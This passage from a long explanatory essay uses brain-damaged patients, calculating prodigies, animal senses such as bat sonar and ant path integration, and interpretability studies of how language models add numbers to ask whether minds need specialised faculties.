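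Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke described another patient, JG, in 1997. JG got only 8% of simple multiplication problems wrong but did not seem to understand what the numbers or operations meant. JG is the closest known human equivalent of Sotala's imaginary creature that multiplies by rule.

Neither patient had lost only one faculty. BRI and LEC both scored below the normal range on a short screening test for dementia, though BRI did normally on a test of reasoning with visual patterns. LEC had trouble seeing a scene as a whole, which may have made the dots harder for her. That can't fully explain her difficulty with numbers, because she was also bad at comparing numbers written as digits. Lemer and colleagues acknowledge that two patients are too few to firmly establish which deficits go together.

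BRI's case also weakens the argument that separate faculties are innate. Her most complete loss was of the multiplication table, which nobody is born knowing. Brain damage can remove something a person learned at school and spare much of the rest, so a selective loss shows how an adult brain divides its work, but not where the division came from.

### Children who struggle with number

Developmental dyscalculia is a lasting difficulty with numbers and arithmetic that low general intelligence or poor teaching does not explain. By most estimates, between 3% and 7% of children have it. The figure depends on the cutoff researchers choose, because arithmetic scores vary continuously, with no gap between children who have the condition and those who don't. Many children with dyscalculia may have a weaker version of a faculty that other children have, rather than lack it entirely.

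Researchers disagree about the cause of dyscalculia. Manuela Piazza and colleagues (2010) found that ten-year-olds with dyscalculia compared sets of dots about as precisely as typical five-year-olds, which suggests a weak approximate number system. But Laurence Rousselle and Marie-Pascale Noël (2007) found that children with mathematical difficulties compared sets normally and were slow only with digits, so their problem seemed to be connecting symbols with quantities. Dénes Szűcs and colleagues (2013) found that children with dyscalculia had weaker visual memory and were worse at ignoring distracting information, but showed no sign of a poor number sense. Dyscalculia may well have several causes, only some of which involve a faculty specific to number.

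Brian Butterworth described a man called Charles who had a degree in psychology but still used his fingers for simple sums. Charles also seemed unable to see at a glance how many things were in a small group. But in later testing, reported by Lemer and colleagues, he performed normally when the display was too brief for counting. He may have had the ability all along and counted out of habit because he didn't trust himself.

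Charles did well despite his difficulty, but the difficulty itself tends to last. When Ruth Shalev and colleagues followed up a group of Israeli children with dyscalculia after six years, 95% were still in the bottom quarter of their school year in arithmetic. A calculator can do the sums for such people, but they still have to work out which sum a problem calls for and notice when a mistyped number has made an answer ten times too large.

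### Dissociations without modules

Even a perfect double dissociation may not reveal two modules. Some brain-damaged patients read concrete words like "table" better than abstract ones like "truth", and others do the reverse, which looks like evidence for separate stores. In 1995 David Plaut reproduced both patterns in an artificial neural network that had no separate stores. The network had learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning, and it represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract ones.

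*Commentary on Thomas*, by James McClelland and Gary Lupyan, explains how this worked. The network had feed-forward connections, which carried information from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which looped back and cleaned up the result. Concrete words had more features for the recurrent connections to work with, so they depended less on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. Random damage to either set could also produce either pattern.

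The network had parts with different jobs, so it would count as modular under the loose definition. But neither part was dedicated to concrete words or to abstract ones. Someone who knew only the patients' scores would have guessed correctly that reading has different parts, but would have been wrong about what those parts do.

Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett went further in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Their network had only one route and one mechanism, yet damaging it produced apparent double dissociations. Random damage usually affects two tasks about equally, but it sometimes impairs one much more than the other, just as a long series of coin tosses occasionally comes out lopsided. These cases lie in the two tails of a bell curve, and the literature will contain many of them if neurologists mostly publish striking cases.

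Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite scores on two tasks, cannot as a general principle reliably uncover the structure of the mind, and that each piece of evidence has to be judged on its merits. The evidence about number is fairly good, because Lemer's group used their theory to predict which abilities would be impaired together. As they predicted, one patient had trouble with both multiplication and counting, and the other with both subtraction and estimation. Chance damage to a uniform system could produce any one of these contrasts, but is less likely to produce the whole set in the predicted direction.

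A further objection applies to conditions present from birth. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that specialised brain areas form gradually during childhood, as regions slightly better suited to some kinds of input come to handle more of that input. A genetic disorder affects this process from the start, so an adult with the disorder has a whole brain that developed differently, rather than a normal brain with one part missing.

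Her best example concerns number. Adults with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, tend to speak relatively well but to be poor with numbers, and they do worse on number tasks than adults with Down syndrome. In 1999 Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues found the opposite pattern in toddlers. Those with Williams syndrome noticed when the number of objects in a picture changed, while those with Down syndrome did not. The problem with number in Williams syndrome therefore apparently arises later, as the child develops, rather than from genes damaging an innate number module.

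In *Commentary on Thomas*, McClelland and Lupyan agree with her about developmental disorders and extend the warning to adults with brain damage. Her objection doesn't refute the whole argument from deficits, because a module in the loose sense doesn't need a genetic blueprint. A digital mind could still benefit from specialised parts, but we couldn't use human disorders to work out which of those parts it must have from the start.

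### Calculating prodigies and imaginary abacuses

If some humans had an extra faculty, we would expect to find it among people with extraordinary abilities. Rüdiger Gamm, a German calculating prodigy, can raise two-digit numbers to the ninth power in his head and divide one prime by another to 60 decimal places. He was poor at arithmetic at school, but he began training at about twenty and practised for up to four hours a day.

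Mauro Pesenti and colleagues scanned Gamm's brain in 2001 while he calculated, and compared it with the brains of six people with no special skill. Gamm used the same areas as the others, plus areas in the right frontal lobe and the inner part of the temporal lobe that normally serve long-term memory for events. The researchers concluded that he was storing intermediate results in long-term memory, which can hold far more than the few items that fit in working memory. Chess masters and waiters who remember long orders seem to do something similar.

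So Gamm was using an ordinary faculty for an unusual purpose. A scan of one man can't show whether his brain was unusual before he started practising, and few people would want to practise for four hours a day. But he did poorly at school, so he probably wasn't born with a calculating module that others lack.

Users of the mental abacus are more informative because there are many of them. Children in India, Japan and elsewhere learn to calculate on an abacus, and then by imagining one and moving its beads. Each column of the Japanese abacus stands for one digit and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each, so seven is shown with the five-bead and two of the one-beads.

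In 2012, Michael Frank and David Barner tested children in the Indian state of Gujarat who had been trained to calculate with an imaginary abacus. The children evidently stored the abacus column by column, and most could manage only three or four columns, which is about the number of separate objects that parallel individuation can track. Even so, four columns can show any number up to 9,999, because each column represents a digit. Repeating speech while calculating disrupted the abacus users much less than it disrupted untrained people, which suggests that the abacus users were calculating with images rather than words.

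Barner, Frank and colleagues later randomly assigned Indian schoolchildren to three years of either abacus lessons or additional standard mathematics lessons. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not improve. Children who started with better spatial memory gained the most. The training gave the abacus group a new way to use their visual memory without increasing its capacity.

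In a sense these children have a faculty that most people lack, a fast, specialised one that handles exact numbers in a format the untrained brain doesn't use. They acquired it by training with an abacus, which counts against the idea that such faculties must be built in. Their ability also means that people's usual performance is a poor measure of what human brains can do. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup, for example, multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers in their heads, which takes 64 single-digit multiplications by the school method.

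### The twins and their primes

Sacks's *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985) seems to describe a stranger ability in autistic twins whom he had met in 1966. They could not do simple arithmetic, yet they exchanged six-digit prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1, for fun. Sacks returned with a book of primes and offered them an eight-digit one. After a long pause, both smiled. As *Oliver Sacks and the Amazing Twins* retells it, one twin then produced a nine-digit number, Sacks replied with a ten-digit prime, and within an hour the twins were exchanging 20-digit numbers, which he had no means of checking.

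If this were true, the twins would have had a native concept of primes. People ordinarily confirm that a number is prime by trying to divide it by every prime up to its square root. For a 20-digit number, that can mean 455 million divisions, which would take more than 14 years at one per second.

In a letter to a journal, Yamaguchi (2006) pointed out that Sacks's book of primes would have been implausibly long. There are 455,052,511 primes with ten digits or fewer, and nearly 51 million with nine or fewer. At 5,000 to a page, even the shorter list would fill more than 10,000 pages. When Yamaguchi asked about the book, Sacks said that it was lost and admitted that it might have gone up to only eight digits. If so, he could not have used it to check the twins' nine-digit numbers either.

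For the smaller numbers, Yamaguchi's *Savant syndrome and prime numbers* suggests incomplete trial division, which means dividing by some small primes and then stopping. Nearly two thirds of six-digit numbers not divisible by any of the 25 primes below 100 are prime, as are almost half of such eight-digit numbers. If the twins used this method, they would often have been right, and an observer who was already amazed might not have counted the mistakes.

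Recent reporting also gives reason to doubt Sacks as a witness. In December 2025 the journalist Rachel Aviv published what Psychiatric Times (2026) calls an exposé, based partly on his unpublished journals. According to Nautilus, Sacks wrote in the journals that he gave his patients "some of my own powers, and some of my phantasies too". He also said in an interview that he had loved primes as a boy, when little else in his life was dependable. This doesn't show that he invented the twins' game, but his word is the only evidence for it, and that is too weak to support a claim about what human brains can do.

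Researchers have properly tested another man, a young autistic man called Michael. *Are prime numbers special?* (Loconsole and Regolin, 2022) reports that he was right about 70% of the time in tests with primes above 10,000, compared with 40% for a mathematically trained person. Below 10,000, he was right 85% of the time. In a later study, his response times rose with the size of the numbers in the same way as those of people using trial division, but he was faster, averaging 35 to 40 seconds compared with their 50 or so.

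Michael had no known mathematical training, so it is puzzling that he could follow such a method. Welling proposed in 1994 that autistic savants see primes instead of calculating them. Nine dots split into three equal groups, but seven dots always leave some over, and someone with an exceptional visual imagination might notice this directly. An experiment by Lorenzo Ciccione and Stanislas Dehaene gives the idea some support for small numbers. Students were quick to say how many dots they saw when the dots formed equal groups, and slower with 5, 7 and 11, where one group had to be different. But as Loconsole and Regolin say, nobody has shown that anyone can picture large numbers in this way.

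Michael's results don't look like perception, which is quick and usually accurate. He needed more than half a minute, took longer over larger numbers and made many mistakes. He may have had an unusual talent for an ordinary method.

### From some humans to all humans

The argument from deficits does support two modest claims. General intelligence does not automatically make up for a missing faculty, as LEC's guesses about the dots showed. And a person can lack a faculty for decades without knowing it. Sacks found out by watching his brother, but if everyone were face-blind, nobody would have given him the idea. So we have very little evidence that our own minds have no gaps if all we know is that we don't feel any.

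The absence of prodigies with an extra faculty is also weak evidence that no other useful faculties are possible. If Yudkowsky is right that complex adaptations are nearly universal within a species, no human would have an extra faculty even if many useful ones were possible.

Missing abilities can show that a mind needs the faculties it normally has, but it is much harder to show that all humans lack further faculties that would be valuable. We know that people who can't recognise tunes lack something because other people can. If all humans lack a faculty, we have no one to compare them with, and so no such evidence that the faculty is possible, let alone useful.

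The cases are also weak evidence about how much a new faculty would matter. The best examples of people who lack one faculty but keep their intelligence are those who can't recognise faces or tunes, and they can still do science, run companies and write books. Losing language does far more damage, but it also disrupts much of the rest of a person's thinking, so it is a worse example of an isolated gap. The argument about digital minds depends on a faculty that humans could lack despite their intelligence, and that would still change what they could think about as much as language or number did. No patient's missing ability clearly meets both conditions.

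*Superintelligence 5* suggested a research project to list talents that humans could feasibly have but don't, and work out what people could achieve with them. Such a list would help the argument more than studying further patients would. Each talent would need to be described specifically enough to test, and the history of the mental abacus suggests first testing whether people can learn the talent.

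## What do animal abilities that humans lack show?

Other species have faculties that humans seem to lack. Bats judge distance by echoes, migratory birds steer by the Earth's magnetic field, and desert ants keep track of the direct way home. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, finds thousands of seeds that it buried months earlier. Researchers have worked out much of what these faculties compute.

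### Echoes and magnetic fields

A bat emits a high-pitched call and judges an object's distance by how long the echo takes to return. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so an echo that arrives after 10 milliseconds has travelled 3.4 metres, to an object 1.7 metres away and back. Bats can tell apart distances that differ by less than a centimetre, according to *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain*. A difference of one centimetre changes the echo's delay by about 60 millionths of a second.

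Neurons in the bat's auditory cortex respond most strongly to particular echo delays. *First come, first served* (Beetz, Kössl and Hechavarría, 2026) reports recordings from 76 small clusters of neurons in nine anaesthetised bats. Clusters tuned to long delays tended to lie further back in the cortex than those tuned to short ones, so the cortex contains a rough map of distance.

One call usually produces several echoes, from objects at different distances. Most clusters responded to the first echo, even when the researchers had made a later one louder. This fits a theory that each call opens a brief window, which closes when an echo arrives or after about 25 milliseconds of silence. If so, a flying bat would know more about the nearest obstacle than about whatever lies behind it. That is sensible for avoiding collisions, but it leaves out information that a mind with other purposes might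 want.

*European Robin Cryptochrome-4a Associates with Lipid Bilayers in an Ordered Manner* explains that migratory songbirds have a magnetic compass in their eyes and process its signals in part of their visual system. The compass responds to the tilt of the magnetic field but not to its polarity, so birds can use it to distinguish the direction of the nearer pole from the direction of the equator, but not north from south.

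Sixty years after the discovery of the magnetic compass, nobody has identified its sensor. The leading hypothesis is that light triggers a reaction in a protein called cryptochrome, creating a pair of molecules with one unpaired electron each. A magnetic field affects how the pair reacts, so the amount of the product could indicate the field's direction. But the Earth's field is very weak. *A hybrid compass mechanism combining radical pairs and magnetite crystals* (Hore, 2026) estimates that a moonless, starlit night provides about 100 times too little light for such a sensor to find a direction to within 5 degrees. If a tiny magnetic crystal next to the protein amplified the field, the same night would provide about 1,000 times more light than necessary. This is a theoretical model, and no one has found the crystals in the right place.

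A bird that the wind has blown off course needs to know its position as well as its compass direction. In *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination*, Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues (2024) put reed warblers in Austria inside a magnetic coil. They changed the tilt of the field, and the angle between magnetic and true north, to match a site in Russia about 2,700 kilometres away. They left the field's strength unchanged, which produced a combination of values that exists nowhere on Earth. Of the 21 birds, 12 showed a clear heading both before and after the change, and their heading shifted as if to make up for the displacement.

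### The way home and the buried seeds

*Cataglyphis* ants search for food on bare North African salt pans, sometimes walking hundreds of metres along a winding path, and then run straight back to the nest. They do this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of their movements. If an ant walks a distance dᵢ in direction θᵢ on each leg of its trip, the vector that leads home is

H = −Σ dᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)

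For example, an ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from home, and its home vector is 30 metres west and 40 metres south. It judges direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance partly by a kind of step counting.

Ants can also use these vectors to take new shortcuts. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to visit two feeders along separate channels whose walls hid every landmark. They then removed the food from one feeder and opened a new channel that led towards the other. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on that feeder's side, whereas ants that knew only one feeder split eight to nine. The walls also hid part of the sky, which distorts an ant's compass in a known way. The ants' searches were off by about the expected amount, so they were evidently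 subtracting one remembered vector from another.

The same system can also fail in ways that reasoning would easily correct. If an experimenter carries an ant from a feeder to its nest entrance, the ant doesn't go in, despite the smell of the nest and the other ants running in and out. It runs away from the nest in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder.

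The nutcracker's ability to find its stored seeds is notable for its scale. Diana Tomback calculated that in the Sierra Nevada one bird may store as many as 32,000 whitebark pine seeds a year in about 7,700 places. Milius's *Where'd I Put That* gives a lower figure of up to 2,500 places and reports an estimate that the bird recovers two thirds of its seeds, up to 13 months later. Early in the year, before rodents find the stores, about two thirds of its attempts to dig up food succeed, far more than if it dug at random.

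*Finding Hidden Caches* describes the spatial memory of food-storing birds as an enhancement of one that is widespread in birds. That may overstate the difference, because *Adding the neuro to cognition* calls the behavioural evidence that food-storing birds have better spatial memory than others equivocal. The evidence is clearer that the hippocampus, a brain area important for spatial memory, grows as birds gain experience of storing food, so experience contributes to a faculty that looks entirely innate.

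### Do these animals understand something we cannot?

Humans lack some of the four faculties more completely than others. People also do path integration, though without seeing polarised light as ants do, and they remember places, though seldom thousands of seed stores. *Birds may represent a useful animal model for studying human mental disorders* even reports some indications that humans can sense magnetic fields. Still, no one can find north by looking for a magnetic pattern in the night sky, so some animals clearly have specialised faculties that humans lack, at least in any usable form.

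Animal abilities that humans lack let animals sense things that humans cannot sense directly, and do some tasks that an unaided human could not. None of them appears to give an animal an idea that humans could not be taught. A schoolchild can learn why multiplying half an echo's delay by the speed of sound gives the distance to an object, and can add up the stages of an ant's journey on squared paper to find the way back to its nest. Humans have also built sonar, magnetometers and satellite navigation, and we understand how bats find moths far better than bats do.

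The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that all this knowledge would still not tell us what it is like to be a bat. If he is right, bats have experiences that we can't fully imagine, but we could still understand the theory, just as a blind person can understand the theory of colour.

Bats are poor evidence that a new sense would add little to a digital mind, because they have no language or mathematics with which to exploit echolocation. Yudkowsky held that a new faculty matters only if the rest of the mind can use what it produces. A digital mind might use information from echoes, or from a less familiar sense, in abstract thought. The most relevant evidence would come from adding a sense to a mind that already reasons well.

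### Giving people a new sense

Some blind people detect obstacles by echo. Many of them used to describe this as a feeling of pressure on the face, and researchers called it "facial vision". In 1944 Michael Supa, Milton Cotzin and Karl Dallenbach showed that the ability depended on hearing by blocking people's ears, which made them lose it. Those who described the pressure had information about obstacles without knowing which sense it came from.

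Expert human echolocators click with their tongues. When Lore Thaler, Stephen Arnott and Melvyn Goodale scanned two blind experts in 2011, recordings that contained echoes activated a part of the brain that processes vision in sighted people. Thaler and colleagues later found that experts could detect a shift of about 3 centimetres in an object half a metre away, which is less precise than a bat but still useful. In 2021 Liam Norman, Thaler and colleagues spent ten weeks training 12 blind and 14 sighted people to echolocate. Both groups improved at judging the size and orientation of objects and at finding their way through virtual mazes, and some people came close to the experts.

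People need a device to sense magnetic north. In 2005 Peter König's group in Osnabrück tested a belt with a ring of small motors, in which the motor nearest to north always vibrated. Four people wore it for six weeks. Two reported that the buzzing had turned into something more like a sense of where they were in relation to other places, while the other two noticed no such change. It is hard to say how much of this was expectation, because the group was so small and everyone in it knew what the belt was for.

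In the 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita pioneered sending images through the skin, using a chair whose 400 vibrating points pressed a camera's picture onto the user's back. Later versions used a grid of electrodes on the tongue, which at first tingles like a fizzy drink. With practice, many users report perceiving objects in front of them rather than patterns on their skin, especially if they move the camera themselves. Gerard Guarniero, a philosophy student who had been blind from birth, spent three weeks with a version that stimulated his back. He wrote that the sensations soon stopped feeling as if they were on his back, and that objects came to have a top, a bottom and sides, but no depth.

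These people gained useful information and, in some cases, a new way of experiencing space. Nobody has reported that they gained ideas others could not follow. However, the devices supply very little data (a few hundred points on the tongue, compared with about a million nerve fibres from each eye), and the data reach an adult brain through a sense already used for something else. A sense built into a mind from the start could do much more, so these experiments are better evidence that humans can acquire new senses than that new senses make little difference.

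### Ayumu against the students

The best-known case of an animal beating humans at a mental task is that of Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five different numerals scattered over a touch screen for 210 milliseconds, barely long enough for an eye movement. White squares then covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they hid. He succeeded about 79% of the time, and none of nine humans came close. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory for such displays than adult humans.

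However, Ayumu had practised the task for many sessions, and the humans had not practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched Ayumu after practice. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students, who did substantially better than Ayumu had. People kept repeating the original claim anyway. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrects a 2012 blog post in which he had repeated it.

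Ayumu may still have an advantage with longer lists. Matsuzawa writes in *Primate Memory* that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals when the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one. In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put the task online as a game for about 170 players. The best players did about as well as Ayumu with five numerals. With nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, only 75 of 2,347 attempts succeeded. But half the players completed no more than about 24 trials, and scores rose with practice, so the game can't show what people could do after years of training.

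Matsuzawa suggests that our ancestors had a memory like Ayumu's and lost it as they acquired language. If so, faculties can compete for room in a brain, and a digital mind with more room might have both that kind of memory and language. Roberts and Quillinan tested a related idea, that the meanings of the numerals interfere with people's performance, by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and arbitrary shapes. People did worse with the replacements, though they were also less familiar with them.

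A comparison between a trained expert and untrained people mostly measures training. The same problem is likely to affect comparisons between a computer program trained on a vast number of examples and people who have just read the instructions. The result also depends on which individuals represent each species. Ayumu's mother scored about the same as students who were new to the task, so a laboratory that had tested only her would have reported no difference.

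### Degree or kind?

Humans also do many things that no other animal does. Darwin wrote in 1871 that the mental gap between humans and other advanced animals was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", a sentence that *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* calls famous and provocative. But he also called the gap "enormous" and "immense" in the same book, as Penn (2011) points out in *why are we so odd*.

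Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that there is a break between animal and human minds. They say animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, such as which object is bigger, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues think the same ability underlies human logic, grammar, causal explanation and understanding of other minds.

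Some experiments seem to contradict Penn and colleagues. In one kind of test, an animal sees a pair of identical things, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, rather than a mixed pair, CD. Several species of ape have passed. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by choosing the pair that is about as varied as the first.

Entropy is one measure of variety. A display of identical icons has an entropy of zero, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while two different icons have only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find "different" much harder to recognise when there are only two icons, but have no extra trouble with "same". Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001 in two baboons that had learned the task with sixteen icons. When the display had only two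 icons, the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials and did as well as before on "same" trials. The change hardly affected two humans.

This is good evidence about how those baboons solved the problem, but it doesn't rule out an animal solving it another way. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they had the early experiences that lead to it in children, though nobody has yet identified those experiences. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, finds the evidence for a gap convincing but asks whether the gap comes from external symbol systems, such as language. If it does, much of the human advantage would be learned.

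A third reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), holds that the gap between humans and other animals looks sharp only because all our closest relatives have died out. If every intermediate species were still alive, the differences might look gradual. The paper also calls the attempt to trace the whole gap to one trait premature.

Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they describe the break between human and animal minds as a difference in the *degree* to which minds approximate a system that manipulates symbols. So the two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. Many small differences of degree can together mean that a chimpanzee will never learn algebra, whether or not we call that a difference in kind.

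### From chimpanzees to digital minds

In one analogy, a digital mind could be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. The analogy is persuasive because it shows that two intelligent minds can differ so much that one cannot follow the other's thoughts, even with patient teaching. Its implications for modules depend on how humans surpassed chimpanzees.

If Penn and colleagues are right, our ancestors gained a new way of representing things in addition to their older abilities, and this made whole fields of thought possible. That would be the best precedent in nature for Bostrom's argument. But the narrow faculties described above, such as a bat's sonar or an ant's home vector, have given animals advantages only in particular tasks. The new ability would apply equally to kinship, tools and physics, and we would usually call an ability that broad general intelligence.

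Another possibility is that humans are mainly better at learning from one another. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy claimed in 2003 that if a child grew up alone on a desert island, its cognitive skills as an adult "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. Bostrom's point about isolated hunter-gatherers doesn't rule this out, because even a small band inherits language and knowledge from thousands of earlier generations.

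Nobody can ethically test the claim about the island. The Nicaraguan homesigners suggest that people can do much without sharing a language, though they lived among people who had one. The attempts to train chimpanzees showed that humans also bring something innate to learning, but it could be a strong tendency to cooperate and imitate rather than modules for particular subjects. The digital counterpart would be minds that copy skills and share discoveries far more efficiently than we do, which is mostly a quantitative advantage.

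A third explanation is working memory. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) concludes that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with about seven for adult humans. It argues that the larger capacity made new forms of thought possible, including recursive reasoning, in which one thought contains another of the same type. The exact figures are doubtful. The estimate for chimpanzees originally came from how they crack nuts, and in a later experiment some chimpanzees searching for food remembered at least their last four choices. Even so, a mind that can relate more things at once could plausibly have thoughts that don't fit in a smaller memory.

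This version of the analogy extends beyond humans. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience of statistics to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. They managed with three variables, struggled with four, and did no better than chance with five. People deal with bigger problems by chunking, or treating a group of related things as a single item. Penn and colleagues point out that chunking makes a relation easier to handle but loses its internal structure, and they explain the baboons' success in this way. A digital mind that could relate twenty variables directly might see our best summaries of a complex system much as we see the baboons' judgements of variety, as a way of getting many answers right without grasping the relation itself.

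## How do present AI models handle numbers?

A mind that runs on a computer chip isn't necessarily as good at arithmetic as the chip is. The chip does billions of additions and multiplications a second and hardly ever makes a mistake, but language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, get some simple sums wrong. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from Meta, contains about eight billion adjustable numbers, called weights. For each piece of text that the model produces, the chip uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it performs roughly 16 billion operations to answer a question like 36 + 59. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave the model every sum of two numbers below 100, and it got 2% of them wrong.

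When a network adds 36 and 59, the chip does arithmetic on the network's weights, not on 36 and 59 themselves. Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that an AI would not necessarily have the advantages of computer programs, which don't get bored or lose their place and run long series of simple steps much faster than people can think. He wrote that "a real AI consumes computing power but is not a computer", any more than a human is a cell. People have to study chemistry even though their cells do it constantly. Unless designers connect a network to a calculator, it has to learn to add from examples, as children do.

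### Numbers as circles

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J, an open model from 2021) and passes the lists through a series of layers that gradually change them. The last list determines which token comes next. Researchers look for patterns in these lists to find out how a model represents a number such as 36.

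Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which all have a single token for each number below 100. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right and Pythia 77.2%. When the researchers ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360, some of its activity repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Another part rose in almost a straight line from 0 to 99. They also included a period of 100, partly because that component was large and partly because our number system uses base 10. They then described the representation of a number *a* with nine terms:

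*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to *a* moves the point by 1/T of a full turn, so it returns to its starting point after T steps. On the period-10 circle, 6, 16 and 36 share one point, six tenths of the way round. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix.

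The researchers tested whether the model uses the helix to add or only produces it as a by-product. They gave GPT-J one sum, replaced its activity for the first number with the helix for a different number, and measured how far the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied all the activity for the new number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial instead of a helix. They also tried ablation, which means disabling parts of a network to see which abilities suffer. Removing the helix harmed addition about as much as removing everything the model represented about the number.

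### Adding 36 and 59

With numbers on circles, a network can add by adding turns.

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| Period 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5, which leaves 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10, which leaves 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It ends in 95 |

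The smaller circles help even though the largest one seems sufficient, because neighbouring numbers on the largest are only 3.6 degrees apart, and a little random variation in the network's activity could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the period-10 circle neighbours are 36 degrees apart, and on the period-2 circle odd and even numbers are on opposite sides. A network can therefore read the last digit fairly reliably from the small circles, and needs only a rough idea of the answer's size. If the last digit is 5 and the size estimate of about 95 is off by less than five, the answer must be 95, because no other number ending in 5 is close enough.

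The network stores cosines and sines rather than turns, so it needs some equivalent of the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. On the period-10 circle, the cosines for 36 and 59 are about −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are about −0.59. The rule gives −1, the cosine of half a turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this but could not isolate the step. They did roughly locate the stages of addition in GPT-J. Layers 9 to 14 mostly bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

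Researchers had already found this method, called the Clock algorithm, in tiny networks that learned to add the way we add hours on a clock. Some of those networks add correctly with a different method, nicknamed Pizza. The helix also accounts less fully for tasks other than addition. When GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, the helix captured less of the relevant activity than a general statistical summary did.

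In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They broke its activity down into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, and found two paths to the answer. The approximate path combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The precise path used only the last digits, going from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together they gave the correct answer, 95.

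The Anthropic researchers compared the last-digit feature to an entry in a table of memorised sums, which differs from the account in which models add by turning circles. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models add with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a definite algorithm. These accounts may be more similar than they sound, because a feature that responds to every number ending in 6 responds to a position on the period-10 circle. The two studies that traced sums in detail also both found that models combine a rough size with an exact last digit.

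When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing found no sign of this method, which is the one taught in schools. Claude's addition thus has one of Fodor's marks of a module, which is that introspection cannot reach its intermediate steps.

### Do all models learn the same code?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system they examined. These included language models of several designs, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and older systems that represent each word by the words that appear near it. The patterns even appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A count can't do arithmetic, so finding these patterns in a network doesn't show that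 the network has learned arithmetic.

They therefore set a harder test, in which a simple classifier had to work out a number's remainder from its representation. The remainder after dividing by 10, for example, is the last digit. They trained networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 85 for the last digit and 96 for odd or even. An LSTM, an older design, scored close to 0 on both, even though its repeating pattern was stronger than the Transformer's.

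This is possible because the pattern depends on averages. In the LSTM, numbers ending in 3 have a different average position from numbers ending in 4, but individual numbers are so scattered that the groups overlap. Fu and colleagues proved that a classifier of this kind needs the repeating pattern, but the pattern alone isn't enough. The LSTM learned usable remainders once they added residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged.

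The training text also affects how well networks learn last digits. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in each passage for those from another passage, the Transformer's last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. When they allowed only one number per stretch of text, it fell to 45. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, it fell to chance. Networks therefore seem to learn a number's last digit from both the words and the other numbers around it.

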